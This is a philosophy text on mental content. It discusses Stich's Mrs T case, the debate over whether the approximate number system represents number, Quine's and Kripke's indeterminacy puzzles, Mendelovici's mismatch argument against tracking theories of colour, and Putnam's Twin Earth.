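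Some philosophers reject the test because they hold that the content of a thought about Venus involves only the planet and the properties the thinker ascribes to it. They can say that the person ignorant of astronomy has two internal names for one planet, so the difference is in the vehicles rather than the content. Saul Kripke's case of Paderewski gives them some support. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a politician with the same name, and does not realise they are the same man. He accepts the sentence "Paderewski had musical talent" when he has the pianist in mind and rejects it when he has the politician in mind. His behaviour shows that he keeps two separate bodies of information, but these philosophers dispute whether that separation is itself a difference in content. John Searle thinks it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that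 every state with content represents its object in some particular way, so that representing Superman differs from representing Clark Kent.

Frege's test compares two thoughts, but Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) describes a person who has lost almost all the beliefs connected to a single thought. Mrs T was a young woman when President McKinley was assassinated in 1901, and the news shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she would still answer that he had been assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what it was to die.

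Most people are inclined to say that Mrs T no longer believes that McKinley was assassinated. Her answer that he was assassinated is not strong evidence that she believes it, because she would probably give it even if she had kept only the words. Her failure to conclude that he is dead is much harder to explain if she still has the belief. If asked to introspect, she might have sincerely reported that she believed it, so the case also shows how psychological role can cast doubt on a report that sounds right.

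Another explanation is that Mrs T still has the thought but can no longer connect it to other things she once knew, which would also stop her from drawing the inference. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to know whether anything about death still affected her, for example whether talk of McKinley's family made her sad. She also lost her understanding of death gradually, and nobody could say which lost inference ended her belief. The evidence is clear before her illness and fairly clear at the end, but in the years between it may not support a precise answer.

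### Does the number sense represent number?

Adults can see at a glance that thirty dots are more than twenty, and many animals seem able to do the same. Psychologists attribute this ability to a number sense, or approximate number system. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between the two numbers, so ten is as easy to tell from five as from twenty, and eight and ten are easier to tell apart than ten and twelve. People seem to have a separate, more exact system for four items or fewer.

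*The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers* (Clarke and Beck, 2021) defends the view that this system represents numbers. Critics such as Tali Leibovich and Titia Gebuis think the experiments may show sensitivity only to quantities that usually go along with number, such as the total area of the dots or how densely they are packed. *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?* illustrates this alternative with two examples. A dog that chooses the larger of two heaps of brown food may only be heading for the larger brown patch, and a fish that joins the bigger shoal may be choosing the one that fills more of its view.

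Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-old infants displays of eight dots until the infants lost interest. The infants looked longer when the display changed to sixteen dots or to four, but not when it changed to twelve. Infants who had lost interest in sixteen dots looked longer at thirty-two or eight, but not at twenty-four. They responded to a twofold difference in number but not to a 1.5-fold difference. Xu and Spelke controlled for brightness, density and the size of the dots.

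The critics reply that no display can control for everything at once. Suppose that eight dots cover two square centimetres each, or sixteen in all. For sixteen dots to cover the same total area, each must cover one square centimetre, so an infant who notices a change may have noticed that the dots are smaller. Some experimenters therefore hold the total area constant on half the trials and the average size constant on the other half. The critics answer that subjects could use size on the first kind of trial and total area on the second.

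Clarke and Beck accept that this could happen, but they object to critics who choose a new cue to explain each result. If infants respond to area on some trials and size on others, some rule should determine which cue they use, and the critics have not supplied one. The comparison of probabilities shows why this complaint is fair. Until someone says in advance which cue the infants will use, the critics' hypothesis gives no particular result a definite probability, so no result can count for or against it.

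The critics' hypothesis is easier to test in a more specific form, which says that infants notice contour length, the combined length of the dots' edges. Starr and Brannon (2015), in *Evidence against continuous variables driving numerical discrimination in infancy*, varied contour length while keeping area and number constant. Seven-month-olds detected a threefold change but missed a twofold one. Starr and Brannon compared this with published results on number from the same method and concluded that infants are no more sensitive to contour than to number. Doubling the number of dots doubles the total contour if the dots stay the same size, and increases it by only about 40% if they shrink to keep the total area constant. Infants who cannot detect a doubling of contour are unlikely to be using contour to notice either change.

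Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences with a fixed number of sounds, then showed them displays with the same or a different number of objects. How long the newborns looked depended on whether the numbers matched. They could not have matched the displays to the sounds by area, because sounds have no area. But critics doubt that newborns can see well enough to separate objects that are close together, and suggest that an infant who has heard "more" may prefer to look at "more". Hilary Barth and colleagues' work with preschoolers avoids the problem of eyesight. Children too young to count reliably could say whether there were more dots or more tones about as well as they could compare dots with dots.

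Some of the best evidence that people don't judge number by area or density comes from adults. When experimenters join pairs of dots with thin lines, people think there are fewer dots. Burr (2026) points out in *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* that the lines add to the texture of the display, so someone who was judging density should not think the number had gone down. A small gap in each line hardly changes the area but greatly weakens the effect. This would be surprising if people were responding to area or density, but we would expect it if they were responding to the number of separate things. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* attributes the effect to how vision groups the joined dots, not to where people direct their attention.

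Marco Cicchini and colleagues asked adults to find the odd one out among three groups of dots. The odd group could differ from the others in number, area or density, and nobody told the participants to attend to number. They were best at spotting it when a change in area and density also changed the number, and worst when area and density changed in opposite directions and left the number the same. If people had mainly compared areas or densities, they should have easily noticed changes in these whether or not the number also changed.

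Animal studies use similar controls. *Quantity discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish suggests hardwired numerical abilities* reports that larvae given a choice between two bars and four showed a preference of about 63% for the four, where 50% would be no preference. The figure was 66% when the groups had the same density, 69% when they had the same total area, 58% when they spread over the same region, and about 60% in a condition that controlled for both area and spread. Even so, the larvae might have used different cues in different conditions. The numbers are also so small that the larvae may have used the more exact system for a few items instead of the approximate one. Evidence from larger numbers and from the brain helps to fill this gap. Burr describes studies by Andreas Nieder and colleagues, who found nerve cells in monkeys that responded selectively to particular numbers, even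 before the monkeys had any training with number.

The influence of other quantities on judgements of number is poor evidence that people don't represent number, since such influences are common among quantities that people clearly do represent. People judge that a group contains more dots when the dots are spread over a larger region, and Gebuis and others have argued that a real number sense would be unaffected by the size of the region. But people's judgements of how long something lasts also depend on its size, and no one concludes that they cannot perceive duration. Judgements of area and density depend on number, too.

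On the other side, some defenders of the number sense have relied heavily on adaptation. After someone has stared at a crowded field of dots, a moderate number of dots in the same place looks like fewer. Burr and John Ross reported this in 2008 and took it to show that vision represents number much as it represents colour. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024) questioned this argument in *Number adaptation*, although Clarke is a philosopher who defends the number sense. On their "old news" account, roughly, people overlook dots that appear where they have just been seeing dots. *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025) supports their criticisms with two new experiments, but suggests that an account in terms of particular dots may be too concrete. Burr replies that the effect also occurs when the dots move around at random.

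The controls make it unlikely that area or density alone explains how older children and adults compare groups, but the evidence about newborns is weaker. *Right idea, wrong magnitude system* (2017) takes a middle position, arguing that infants already represent number independently of continuous quantities, but that representations of the two remain closely connected even in adults.

The brain may still estimate number from area and density. Clarke and Beck compare this to depth perception. The visual system works out depth from several cues, including differences between the two eyes' images and the way nearby objects shift as the viewer moves. But people perceive depth and not merely the cues, and supposing that they do gives a single explanation of how they judge distances when the available cues change. Clarke and Beck think that supposing that people perceive number similarly explains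 what they do across many displays and senses, which a list of cues would not.

The experiments are less useful against another objection, that the system is too imprecise to represent numbers. Twenty-three is exactly one more than twenty-two, but no one can reliably tell twenty-three dots from twenty-two at a glance. Some critics conclude that the system represents "numerosities", which are like numbers but less exact. Clarke and Beck answer that people can represent a precise thing imprecisely, as when someone says that a man weighs as much as a professional American football player. A critic might reply that if there are ten dots, "about nine" is correct and "exactly nine" is not, so the two phrases seem to differ in what they represent and not just in how they represent it.

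Clarke and Beck's article drew 26 commentaries, to which they replied in *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*. One commentary, *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021), argues that everything Clarke and Beck explain by supposing that people represent numbers could be explained equally well by supposing that people represent multitudes of objects. If so, an infant who represents a multitude of eight dots will look, choose and show surprise just like one who represents the number eight, and further controls for area or density would not help to decide between the two hypotheses.

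### Rabbits, rabbit parts and quus

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that this problem is everywhere. He imagined a linguist working with people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to undetached rabbit parts, the ears, legs and so on of an intact rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points to one points to the other.

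Counting doesn't settle whether "gavagai" means rabbit or rabbit part, even though one rabbit has many parts. The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But he would have to ask in the local language, and the expression he translates as "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". On that translation, the answers fit rabbit parts as well as they fit rabbits. Behaviour without words is ambiguous in the same way. A hunter who sets one trap for one rabbit might be setting it for one connected collection of rabbit parts.

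Kripke raised a similar doubt about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Nadia has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We assume that she means addition by "plus", but perhaps she means quus, an operation that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past answers are equally probable under both hypotheses, so they don't change the odds, however many we collect.

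If we ask Nadia for 68 plus 57 and she answers 125, she probably does not mean quus. But we can define another operation that differs from addition only for numbers so large that she would die before finishing the sum. Her actual and possible answers cannot rule out every operation of this kind. We also cannot say that she means whatever operation fits her answers, because she sometimes makes mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry a digit, her answers fit some strange operation better than they fit addition, and we call them mistakes only because we already assume that she means to add.

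When the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, their relative odds depend on how plausible they were to begin with. A psychologist may therefore reasonably favour the hypothesis that Nadia adds, which is far simpler than the hypothesis that she performs some operation with an arbitrary exception. Kripke's answer was that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, and he asked what fact about Nadia makes it true that she means plus. Quine went further and denied that there need be any fact about whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to their parts.

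Inferences between internal states leave even more room for alternative interpretations. Mendelovici and Bourget (2018), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, show this with a method adapted from Hilary Putnam. Suppose that Nadia has an internal name for her cup, another for her saucer, and a representation BLUE that applies to the cup but not the saucer. We can reinterpret these so that each name stands for the other object, and BLUE applies to the saucer but not the cup and otherwise applies to the same things as before. The thought that correctly represented the cup as blue now correctly represents the saucer as having the new property that BLUE stands for.

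If we make the same exchange in interpreting everything else she can think, her true thoughts stay true and her false ones stay false. We can make it only for the actual situation and keep the interpretation of other possible situations unchanged, so whatever followed from a thought before still follows from it. Her inferences therefore fit both interpretations. By exchanging many more objects, we could produce interpretations that differ from the original almost everywhere.

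One might reply that thoughts also make other thoughts more or less probable, and that these relations might not hold after the exchange, but Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that objective probabilities connect every pair of thoughts. A simpler reply is that psychological role includes what Nadia does with the things around her. The state we took to be about the cup occurs when the cup is in front of her, and it leads her to pick up the cup. This is good reason to reject the saucer interpretation. Mendelovici and Bourget object to using such connections to explain what content is, but that is no reason to ignore them as evidence. However, these connections don't help us decide whether a thought is about rabbits or rabbit parts, because the two are always in the same place.

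### Does determinate content require consciousness?

George Graham, Terence Horgan, John Tienson and others think these cases show that content comes from consciousness. People think about rabbits, not undetached rabbit parts, but in these philosophers' view nothing about causes, inferences, behaviour or brain activity makes this so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth and still cannot tell whether people are thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. But what it is like to think about a rabbit differs from what it is like to think about undetached rabbit parts, so these philosophers conclude that conscious experience gives the thought its determinate content.

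A follower of Quine would reject the starting point. It seems to Nadia that she is thinking about rabbits, but she would use the word "rabbit" to report this, and an interpreter can reinterpret her report in the same way as everything else she says. Defenders of the argument find this incredible when they consider their own thoughts. They do not have to interpret themselves from outside, and they think it obvious that they mean one thing and not the other. The strength of this evidence depends on how far introspection can be trusted on such a fine distinction. The everyday abilities that support trust in introspection, such as correcting a slip of the tongue, would work equally well on either interpretation.

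Many philosophers accept that content is determinate but think physical facts are enough to determine it. David Lewis suggested that some contents are more natural than others, and that a thinker has the most natural contents that fit her behaviour. Rabbits are a more natural kind than undetached rabbit parts, and addition is more natural than quus. On this view, the simplicity that leads psychologists to prefer a hypothesis is also part of what makes it true. A defender of the argument can ask why a mind's contents should depend on which properties in the world are natural, and whether Lewis's proposal allows for people who think about unnatural things.

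Adam Pautz has pointed out that the argument leads to a form of dualism about consciousness, which many people will find hard to accept. If the physical facts determine a person's conscious experiences, and her experiences determine what she is thinking about, then the physical facts determine what she is thinking about, and the Martian could in principle work it out. So anyone who holds that consciousness determines content but the physical facts do not must also hold that the physical facts do not determine which experiences people have. Some defenders of the argument may welcome this, but someone who thinks there are good reasons to believe that the mind is physical has equally good reasons to reject one of the premises.

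The argument also requires that thinking of rabbits be a different experience from thinking of rabbit parts, which is at least as controversial as the claims about the character of thought that divide Pitt and Levine. The arithmetical case is even harder. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition is an experience with its own special quality, like a headache, and could not see how this would help. If Nadia had a particular headache every time she thought of the plus sign, she could not use it to work out what 68 plus 57 is.

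Defenders can reply that the experience of understanding "plus", unlike a headache, has meaning without needing an interpretation. On Mendelovici's version of the phenomenal intentionality theory, the character of an experience is its content. But for abstract concepts, as *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* explains, she relies on mental tags that get their full meaning from what the thinker would judge on reflection. Nadia would no doubt judge on reflection that by "plus" she means addition for all numbers, however large. Kripke could ask the same question about her words "addition" and "all numbers". A defender of Mendelovici's view would then have to say either that some experience presents the whole of addition, or that what Nadia means is less determinate than it seems to her.

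## Testing theories of content: the case of colour

Nadia is looking at her blue cup, which reflects some of the light that falls on it and absorbs the rest. The proportion it reflects at each wavelength is its surface reflectance, which is the same in sunlight and under a lamp. If her experience of blue tracks anything about the cup, it is probably this reflectance or something closely related to it. Tracking theories therefore imply that her experience represents a reflectance. But the blue she seems to see is a plain quality spread over the cup's surface, and nothing about it suggests wavelengths or proportions.

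Mendelovici bases her main objection to tracking theories, the mismatch argument, on this contrast. Set out in steps, it says:

1. Tracking theories predict that experiences of colour represent surface reflectances, or something closely related to them.
2. Introspection and psychological role indicate that experiences of colour represent simple qualities.
3. These simple qualities are not reflectances.
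4. So the prediction is false, and so are the theories that make it.

Stratman considers her case against tracking theories the strongest part of her book. She calls a quality simple if it has no ingredients and is neither a disposition to do something nor a relation to something else. David Chalmers calls such qualities edenic colours. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, he imagines an Eden where objects had perfect colours and people were directly aware of them. Such a place may be impossible, but he thinks our experience presents the world as though we lived there.

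To support the second premise, Mendelovici and Bourget argue that people can tell by introspection that they are seeing something like an edenic colour, just as they can tell what they are thinking about. They think psychological role supports the same conclusion. Someone who sees a cup's particular shade of blue cannot infer from it how much light the cup reflects at any wavelength. She does not form beliefs about reflectances or take herself to be seeing them, and nothing she does with the cup suggests that she represents it as having a reflectance. A tracking theorist could propose that her experience tracks something else, such as the cup's disposition to cause certain experiences in people, but her experience does not seem to be about a disposition either.

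### Being wrong in the same way every time

Mendelovici thinks that nothing has simple blueness, so on her view every experience of a blue cup is mistaken. Woodward, in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, can just about accept this for colour. He finds it much harder to accept for moods and emotions, which she treats similarly, because it would mean no person or thing has ever had the quality people feel in grief. It may also seem odd that people get around so well using a sense that is always wrong.

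Mendelovici borrows the distinction between validity and reliability from statistics. A valid test measures what it is meant to measure, while a reliable test gives much the same result each time. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, critics of the SAT, an American college entrance test, say it predicts college success poorly, but people who retake it tend to get similar scores. The scores must therefore reflect something about the people who take it, perhaps how long they prepared or how much their parents earn.

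A mental state can be reliable but inaccurate. In her 2016 paper, Mendelovici says that a representation reliably misrepresents a property for an organism if it meets three conditions. It represents the property, the organism is wrong whenever it uses the representation to ascribe the property to something, and these ascriptions regularly occur in the presence of a particular type of thing. Nadia's representation BLUE meets these conditions if it represents simple blueness, nothing is simply blue, and surfaces with certain reflectances regularly cause her to apply it. She can still use BLUE in true thoughts, such as that blue is more like purple than like yellow, because she isn't ascribing blueness to anything.

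Reliable misrepresentation differs from other kinds of error. If Nadia hallucinates a blue cup during a fever, nothing in the room regularly makes her do so. If she mistakes a cow for a horse one night, her representation HORSE is still accurate at other times. Illusions are harder to distinguish from reliable misrepresentation because they are regular. For example, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical circle surrounded by small ones, however often someone checks. But people's experiences of size are mostly accurate outside such arrangements, whereas their experiences of colour are never accurate if Mendelovici is right.

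The Penrose triangle is hard to classify. It is a drawing of a solid object that could not exist, so anyone who sees it as having that shape is wrong every time. Mendelovici suggests excluding it by requiring that a whole system of representations be mistaken. Colour representation would meet this requirement, but shape representation does not, because we represent some shapes correctly.

### Why tracking theories leave little room for it

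Even someone who doubts that colour is a case of reliable misrepresentation might accept that it could be. Mendelovici argues that tracking theories make this practically impossible, because reliable misrepresentation is so useful. A woman who always misrepresents her car as red can still find it in a car park. Even if nothing is really sweet or bitter in the way people experience these qualities, someone who experiences sugary foods as sweet and many poisons as bitter will still eat the sugar and spit out the poison.

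On an optimal-functioning theory, a state represents whatever it corresponds to when it helps its owner to survive or flourish. Michael Tye has defended a theory of roughly this kind. On such a theory, a state cannot misrepresent while it is helping in this way. Colour experiences plainly do help people to find their cars and choose ripe strawberries, so the theory implies that these experiences cannot always misrepresent.

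On evolutionary-function theories, such as Dretske's and Millikan's, content depends instead on what it helped our ancestors to respond to. These theories allow reliable misrepresentation if the world has changed. Suppose that our ancestors' world contained simple colours, which have since disappeared, and that our colour experiences now respond only to reflectances. Our experiences might still represent simple colours, because responding to those colours helped our ancestors. But responding to reflectances helps us now, so natural selection would eventually make reflectances the content of our descendants' experiences. On these theories, a generation can be wrong about colour in this way only if its ancestors were right, and the error will not last. Mendelovici, however, thinks that such a useful error could be passed on indefinitely.

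Fodor's asymmetric-dependence theory has trouble for a different reason. On his view, BLUE represents simple blueness only if reflectances would not cause BLUE unless simple blueness did. To test this condition, we consider the situation most like our own in which simple blueness does not cause BLUE. If nothing is simply blue, that situation is our own, where reflectances cause BLUE, so the condition fails.

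Fodor could reply that a causal law can concern something that does not exist. It might be a law that unicorn horn makes poisoned water safe to drink, although there are no unicorns. A similar law might connect simple blueness with BLUE, and the connection between reflectances and BLUE might depend on it. Mendelovici answers that the connection with reflectances is already as strong as the one between horses and HORSE, Fodor's own model of a strong connection. There is no reason apart from the theory to suppose that a law with no instances is stronger still. It is also unclear why a visual system that evolved to respond to reflectances would respond to simple blueness if there were any.

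All these theories have difficulty explaining reliable misrepresentation. They say that a state's content is whatever the state corresponds to when it succeeds in some way other than being accurate, such as being useful or having a strong causal connection to something. This implies that a state can be inaccurate only if it also fails in this other way. Hallucinations and occasional mistakes usually do, but a state that reliably misrepresents may be inaccurate without failing in any other way.

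A tracking theorist might say that her theory is true only of the actual world, and that creatures in other possible worlds could reliably misrepresent colours. Mendelovici replies that this concedes too much. Those creatures would have useful, stable connections to reflectances without representing them, so tracking would not be enough for representation. The theorist could add that tracking is enough when some further condition holds, as it does in our world. She would then have to say what the condition is, and it might turn out to explain representation more than tracking does.

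### From useful experiences to the existence of colours

Mendelovici also argues that tracking theories make it too easy to discover that colours exist. A tracking theorist can reason as follows:

1. I have experiences of red.
2. At least some of these experiences are useful, or succeed in whatever other way my theory says fixes their content.
3. According to my theory, if I represent red in such circumstances, then red is really there.
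4. So some things are red.

Someone could know the first two premises without examining any tomatoes, or even deciding what it would take for a tomato to be red. People do not usually settle whether something exists this way. To find out whether Bigfoot exists, they look for Bigfoot or for large footprints. Mendelovici thinks that to find out whether colours exist, they should examine the surfaces of objects.

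Artiga replies that there is nothing wrong with the inference, because the property a visual system evolved to represent must have existed when it evolved. According to Mendelovici, he thinks philosophers and scientists already reason this way. For example, some philosophers have argued that the concept of a carburettor cannot be innate, and Artiga takes their reason to be that there were no carburettors when our ancestors evolved. Mendelovici answers that their actual reason was that the concept would have been useless. Natural selection favours useful representations, and a representation can be useful without being accurate.

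People often learn about one subject from a theory of another, as when the physics of radioactive decay helped geologists work out the age of the Earth. But the geologists still had to examine rocks, whereas a tracking theory lets us draw conclusions about the colour of tomatoes without examining any. This supports Mendelovici's complaint that the tracking theorist has looked in the wrong place.

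How much the complaint matters depends partly on what red is. If red is a reflectance, the conclusion that colours exist is harmless, since nobody doubts that tomatoes reflect light. It seems outrageous only if red is a simple quality that physicists have never found on any surface. Mendelovici can reply that nobody should be able to conclude that colours exist before deciding what they are. But a tracking theorist with independent reasons to think red is a reflectance will not find the conclusion troubling.

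David Bourget suggested another defence to her, that nobody is entitled to accept a tracking theory without first establishing that colours exist. Tracking theorists would then learn nothing new from the argument. He also pointed out that, in that case, they would have accepted their theories on too little evidence. Studying frogs and beavers would not be enough to establish a general theory, because theorists would also have to show that colours and the other properties people seem to perceive are real.

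### Could blue be a reflectance without seeming to be one?

Some philosophers do try to show that colours are real by saying what they are. In *Color realism and color science*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) argue that tomatoes, radishes and rubies really are coloured, and that their colours are types of reflectance. They acknowledge that this is probably a minority opinion, at least among colour scientists. Mizrahi (2022) quotes one of their reasons, which is that the object looks coloured and the light does not, so a colour must be a property of the object's surface.

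If they are right, Nadia's experience can represent a simple-looking blue and a reflectance at once, because the blue is a reflectance. She cannot tell by introspection that blue is a reflectance, just as people could not tell by looking at water that it was H2O. This reply, which Pautz attributes to them, challenges the third premise of the mismatch argument.

Mendelovici says that blue seems simple to introspection. This could mean that Nadia does not notice any ingredients in blue, or that blue positively seems to her to have none. The first does not imply the second, just as failing to notice that a grey area in a newspaper photograph consists of black dots does not amount to seeing that it has no dots. Only the second reading would give evidence against Byrne and Hilbert, and it is doubtful that introspection can tell the two apart. The everyday abilities that give us reason to trust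 introspection, such as choosing the right lens in an eye test, do not require people to know whether a colour has hidden ingredients.

The evidence from psychological role has a similar weakness. Nadia infers nothing about wavelengths from the blue of her cup. We would expect this if her experience represented a simple quality, but also if it represented a reflectance without revealing that it was one. Because the observation is about equally probable on both hypotheses, it does not change the odds between them. The inferences she does make do not distinguish the hypotheses either. Mendelovici mentions that someone who sees a thing as having one colour will usually infer that it does not have certain others, but a surface with one type of reflectance also cannot have another incompatible type.

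Mendelovici replies that there is little reason to believe that the blue people see is a reflectance, whereas people accepted that water was H2O because that identity explained a great deal about how water behaves. She can also appeal to her view that a content's superficial features make it the content it is. On that view, a simple content could not be a reflectance, but her opponents need not accept it. Pautz thinks she is too quick to dismiss the identity of blue with a reflectance as poorly motivated.

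Woodward accepts that people are aware of simple colour qualities, but he doubts that their experiences always represent these qualities. He describes a corner of his office where two white walls meet a white ceiling. The light falls on each surface differently, so he is aware of many shades of white and grey, but the surfaces also look the same colour. He suggests that the varied shades belong to his experience itself, and that the experience represents a uniform white. David Papineau makes a sharper separation, holding that sensory consciousness is distinct from sensory representation. If either is right, someone who introspects a simple blue may be noticing a quality of her experience and mistaking it for something the experience represents.

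Mendelovici could reply that Woodward's experience represents both the colour of the wall and how brightly it is lit. This would also explain how the wall can look both uniform and varied, without placing any whiteness in the experience. Woodward's example does not settle which explanation is correct, but it shows that a person can be right about which qualities she is aware of and still be unsure which of them are content.

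### One property, presented in two ways

A tracking theorist might accept that seeing blue is very different from thinking about a reflectance, and explain this by saying that people can represent the same property in two ways. In *Tracking representationalism*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2013) describe a version of this reply in which scientists represent the property of Nadia's cup through measurements and theories, while Nadia represents it by having an experience. These ways of representing work so differently that people find it hard to see that they concern one property. Bourget and Mendelovici doubt that this reply succeeds, but note that philosophers still debate it.

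Fodor's version uses modes of presentation, which are ways of thinking of a thing. Perhaps Nadia's experience presents a reflectance as a simple blue, much as people can think of Venus as the evening star. Mendelovici and Bourget object that the mode of presentation, not the reflectance, then explains everything people notice about the content. Tye says instead that colour experience represents reflectances nonconceptually, which means roughly that Nadia can see one without a concept of it. They reply that this does not explain how something so unfamiliar comes to seem like familiar blue. A newborn who sees a triangle without the concept of a triangle presumably still sees something three-sided.

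Their objection to modes of presentation is too strong as it stands. The difference between thinking of the evening star and the morning star explains a lot about what people infer, but both thoughts can still be about Venus. Similarly, a reflectance could help explain why Nadia's experience is accurate when the cup is blue and inaccurate when a white cup under a blue light looks blue to her.

Fodor's defenders have a harder time saying what the blue way of presenting the cup is. If Nadia's experience presents the cup as having a simple quality, it represents that quality, even if it also represents a reflectance. It is then partly inaccurate, because the cup lacks the simple quality. If the blueness is only a feature of her experience and does not describe the cup, the reply avoids this problem. But then the blue she seems to see on the cup is not part of the content. That would be a surprising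 result for theorists such as Tye and Dretske, who hold that what a conscious experience is like depends on what it represents.

### Shape, taste and the structure of colour

Pautz thinks there is a positive reason to identify colours with reflectances. When someone sees a round tomato, the roundness is plausibly a real property of the tomato, and the person represents it by tracking it, as Mendelovici concedes. Pautz suggests that the simplest and most uniform hypothesis may therefore be that the person represents the tomato's red in the same way, and that red is also a real property of the tomato.

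This gives some support to the claim that red is a reflectance, but shape differs from colour in what people can infer from seeing it. Someone who sees that a coin is round can infer that it will roll and fit through a round hole, and can recognise its shape by touch. These inferences concern the property that their visual system tracks. Nobody can make similar inferences about light from seeing red. A uniform theory therefore has to explain why experience reveals so much about one property and so little about the other. The explanation may be that people can touch shapes and move around them, but treating shape and colour uniformly does not by itself explain the difference.

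Pautz himself thinks tracking theories fail, but that defeating them may take arguments that are more empirical than Mendelovici's appeal to introspection. Gatzia offers one in *Reliable color misrepresentation and color vision*, arguing that our colour experiences do reliably misrepresent. The eye's cone and rod cells both respond to some wavelengths more than others, and they work together to make objects stand out. People often assume instead that cones record colours and rods record only light and dark. As a room gets darker, vision becomes more sensitive to shorter wavelengths, so a blue object starts to look brighter than a red one beside it. Patches that reflect the same light can look blue, yellow or grey against different backgrounds. Gatzia concludes that the function of colour vision is to make things visible, not to detect their colours.

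Gatzia moves too quickly from this conclusion to the claim that colour experience always misrepresents. The visual system might make a strawberry visible by detecting that its reflectance differs from that of the leaves. The effects of dim light and background could also be illusions in a system that is usually accurate. Still, the evidence is a problem for anyone who uses evolution to show that colours are reflectances. In a passage Gatzia quotes, Byrne and Hilbert say it would be an embarrassment for their view if detecting reflectances were not one of the functions of colour vision. They also admit that natural selection could have favoured a visual system that detects differences in reflectance accurately without getting the reflectances themselves right. To rely on evolution, they need evidence that the visual system does more than detect these differences.

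Pautz's own empirical argument is that if the colours people experience were the reflectances that cause those experiences, similarities among the colours should match similarities among the reflectances, and they do not. People experience a certain violet as more like a certain red than either is like a certain yellow. But the reflectances that cause the experiences of violet and red are each more like the one that causes the experience of yellow than like each other. Purple also looks like a mixture of red and blue, while a pure blue does not look like a mixture of anything, and there is no corresponding difference between their reflectances.

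Taste provides more examples. Some chemicals that have the same atoms as the sweetener aspartame, but in a different spatial arrangement, taste very different from it. Yet a wide variety of chemicals taste bitter. If taste experiences simply represented the chemicals they track, it would be puzzling that similarity in taste matches chemical similarity so poorly.

To make these comparisons, a person only has to say which of two samples is more like a third. She does not have to tell by introspection whether blue is simple. Psychologists can also check her answers by watching how she sorts the samples and which ones she confuses. Unlike the puzzle about missing inferences, the mismatch remains when colours are identified with reflectances, because if violet and red are reflectances, they must be as similar as those reflectances are.

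Those who think colour experiences represent reflectances can ask in what respect the reflectances have to be similar. Mendelovici and Bourget themselves mention that, on a standard model of colour vision, experiences of red and violet both activate the same "red channel" in the visual system. The reflectances that cause these experiences are therefore alike in their effect on people, even if they differ physically in most other ways. However, the resemblance that people see between red and violet seems to be between the colours themselves. If experience represents it that way, experience is wrong about the resemblance, and tracking theories again have to explain how such a stable and useful error is possible.

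Karen Neander, who accepted that the patterns do not match, could say that experience does not represent the resemblance at all. Perhaps people judge violet and red to be alike only because the vehicles in their brains are alike. But this makes it harder for her to explain how people represent colours that their ancestors never encountered. Her general explanation of how people represent new things was that a system of representations can mirror the similarities among the things it represents, so a new representation can get its content from its place in the system. This could have accounted for Hume's missing shade of blue, which a person can imagine without ever having seen it. The explanation does not apply to colour, though, because colour representations do not mirror the similarities among reflectances. Neander dismissed the missing shade as too far-fetched to worry about. Mendelovici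 and Bourget reply that neon colours may be a real example, since our ancestors may never have seen any.

The evidence from similarity is therefore a stronger objection to tracking theories than the claim that blue seems simple. It counts most against theories on which representing a colour is just tracking a reflectance. A theorist could respond that the structure of the brain also helps to determine which colours people represent. Her theory might then predict people's judgements of similarity correctly, but it would no longer explain the content of colour experience by tracking alone. The evidence from similarity does not show that the colours people represent are simple, or that nothing has them. To reach those conclusions, Mendelovici still needs introspection to reveal more than how one colour compares with another.

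## Contents that depend on the environment

Nadia can inspect the blue she seems to see when she looks at her cup, but many philosophers think that some contents depend on facts nobody could discover by introspection, such as the chemistry of the liquid in the nearest lake. They call such content broad. Two people who are exactly alike internally can differ in the broad content of their thoughts if they live in different surroundings. Narrow content depends only on what is inside a person, so internal duplicates always share it.

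### Water on Twin Earth and arthritis in the thigh

The best-known argument for broad content is a piece of science fiction. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Some of its people speak English, but the liquid they call "water" is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and his double on Twin Earth matches him in appearance, feelings and inner speech. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the double could not really be an exact copy, but philosophers agree to ignore this.)

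Putnam argued that even in 1750 Oscar's word "water" applied only to H2O, and his double's only to XYZ. He based this on how people explain such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around her call water. Scientists may take a long time to find out which samples are the same liquid. If a traveller had shown Oscar a glass of XYZ and Oscar had called it water, he would have been wrong, though nobody could have corrected him for another fifty years or so.

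Putnam's argument is about words, but other philosophers soon extended it to thoughts. Oscar's thought that water is wet is about H2O, and his double's matching thought is about XYZ. If thoughts with the same content must be about the same thing, the two thoughts differ in content. A critic can accept Putnam's claims about reference and still reject the premise that thoughts with the same content must be about the same thing.

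The argument can be made with real examples instead of imaginary planets. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same concept of both, yet he still meant elms by "elm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives the example of "chicory" and "endive", which swap meanings between American and British English. An American and a Briton who cannot tell the two salad leaves apart might be alike in every relevant internal respect and still mean different plants by "chicory".

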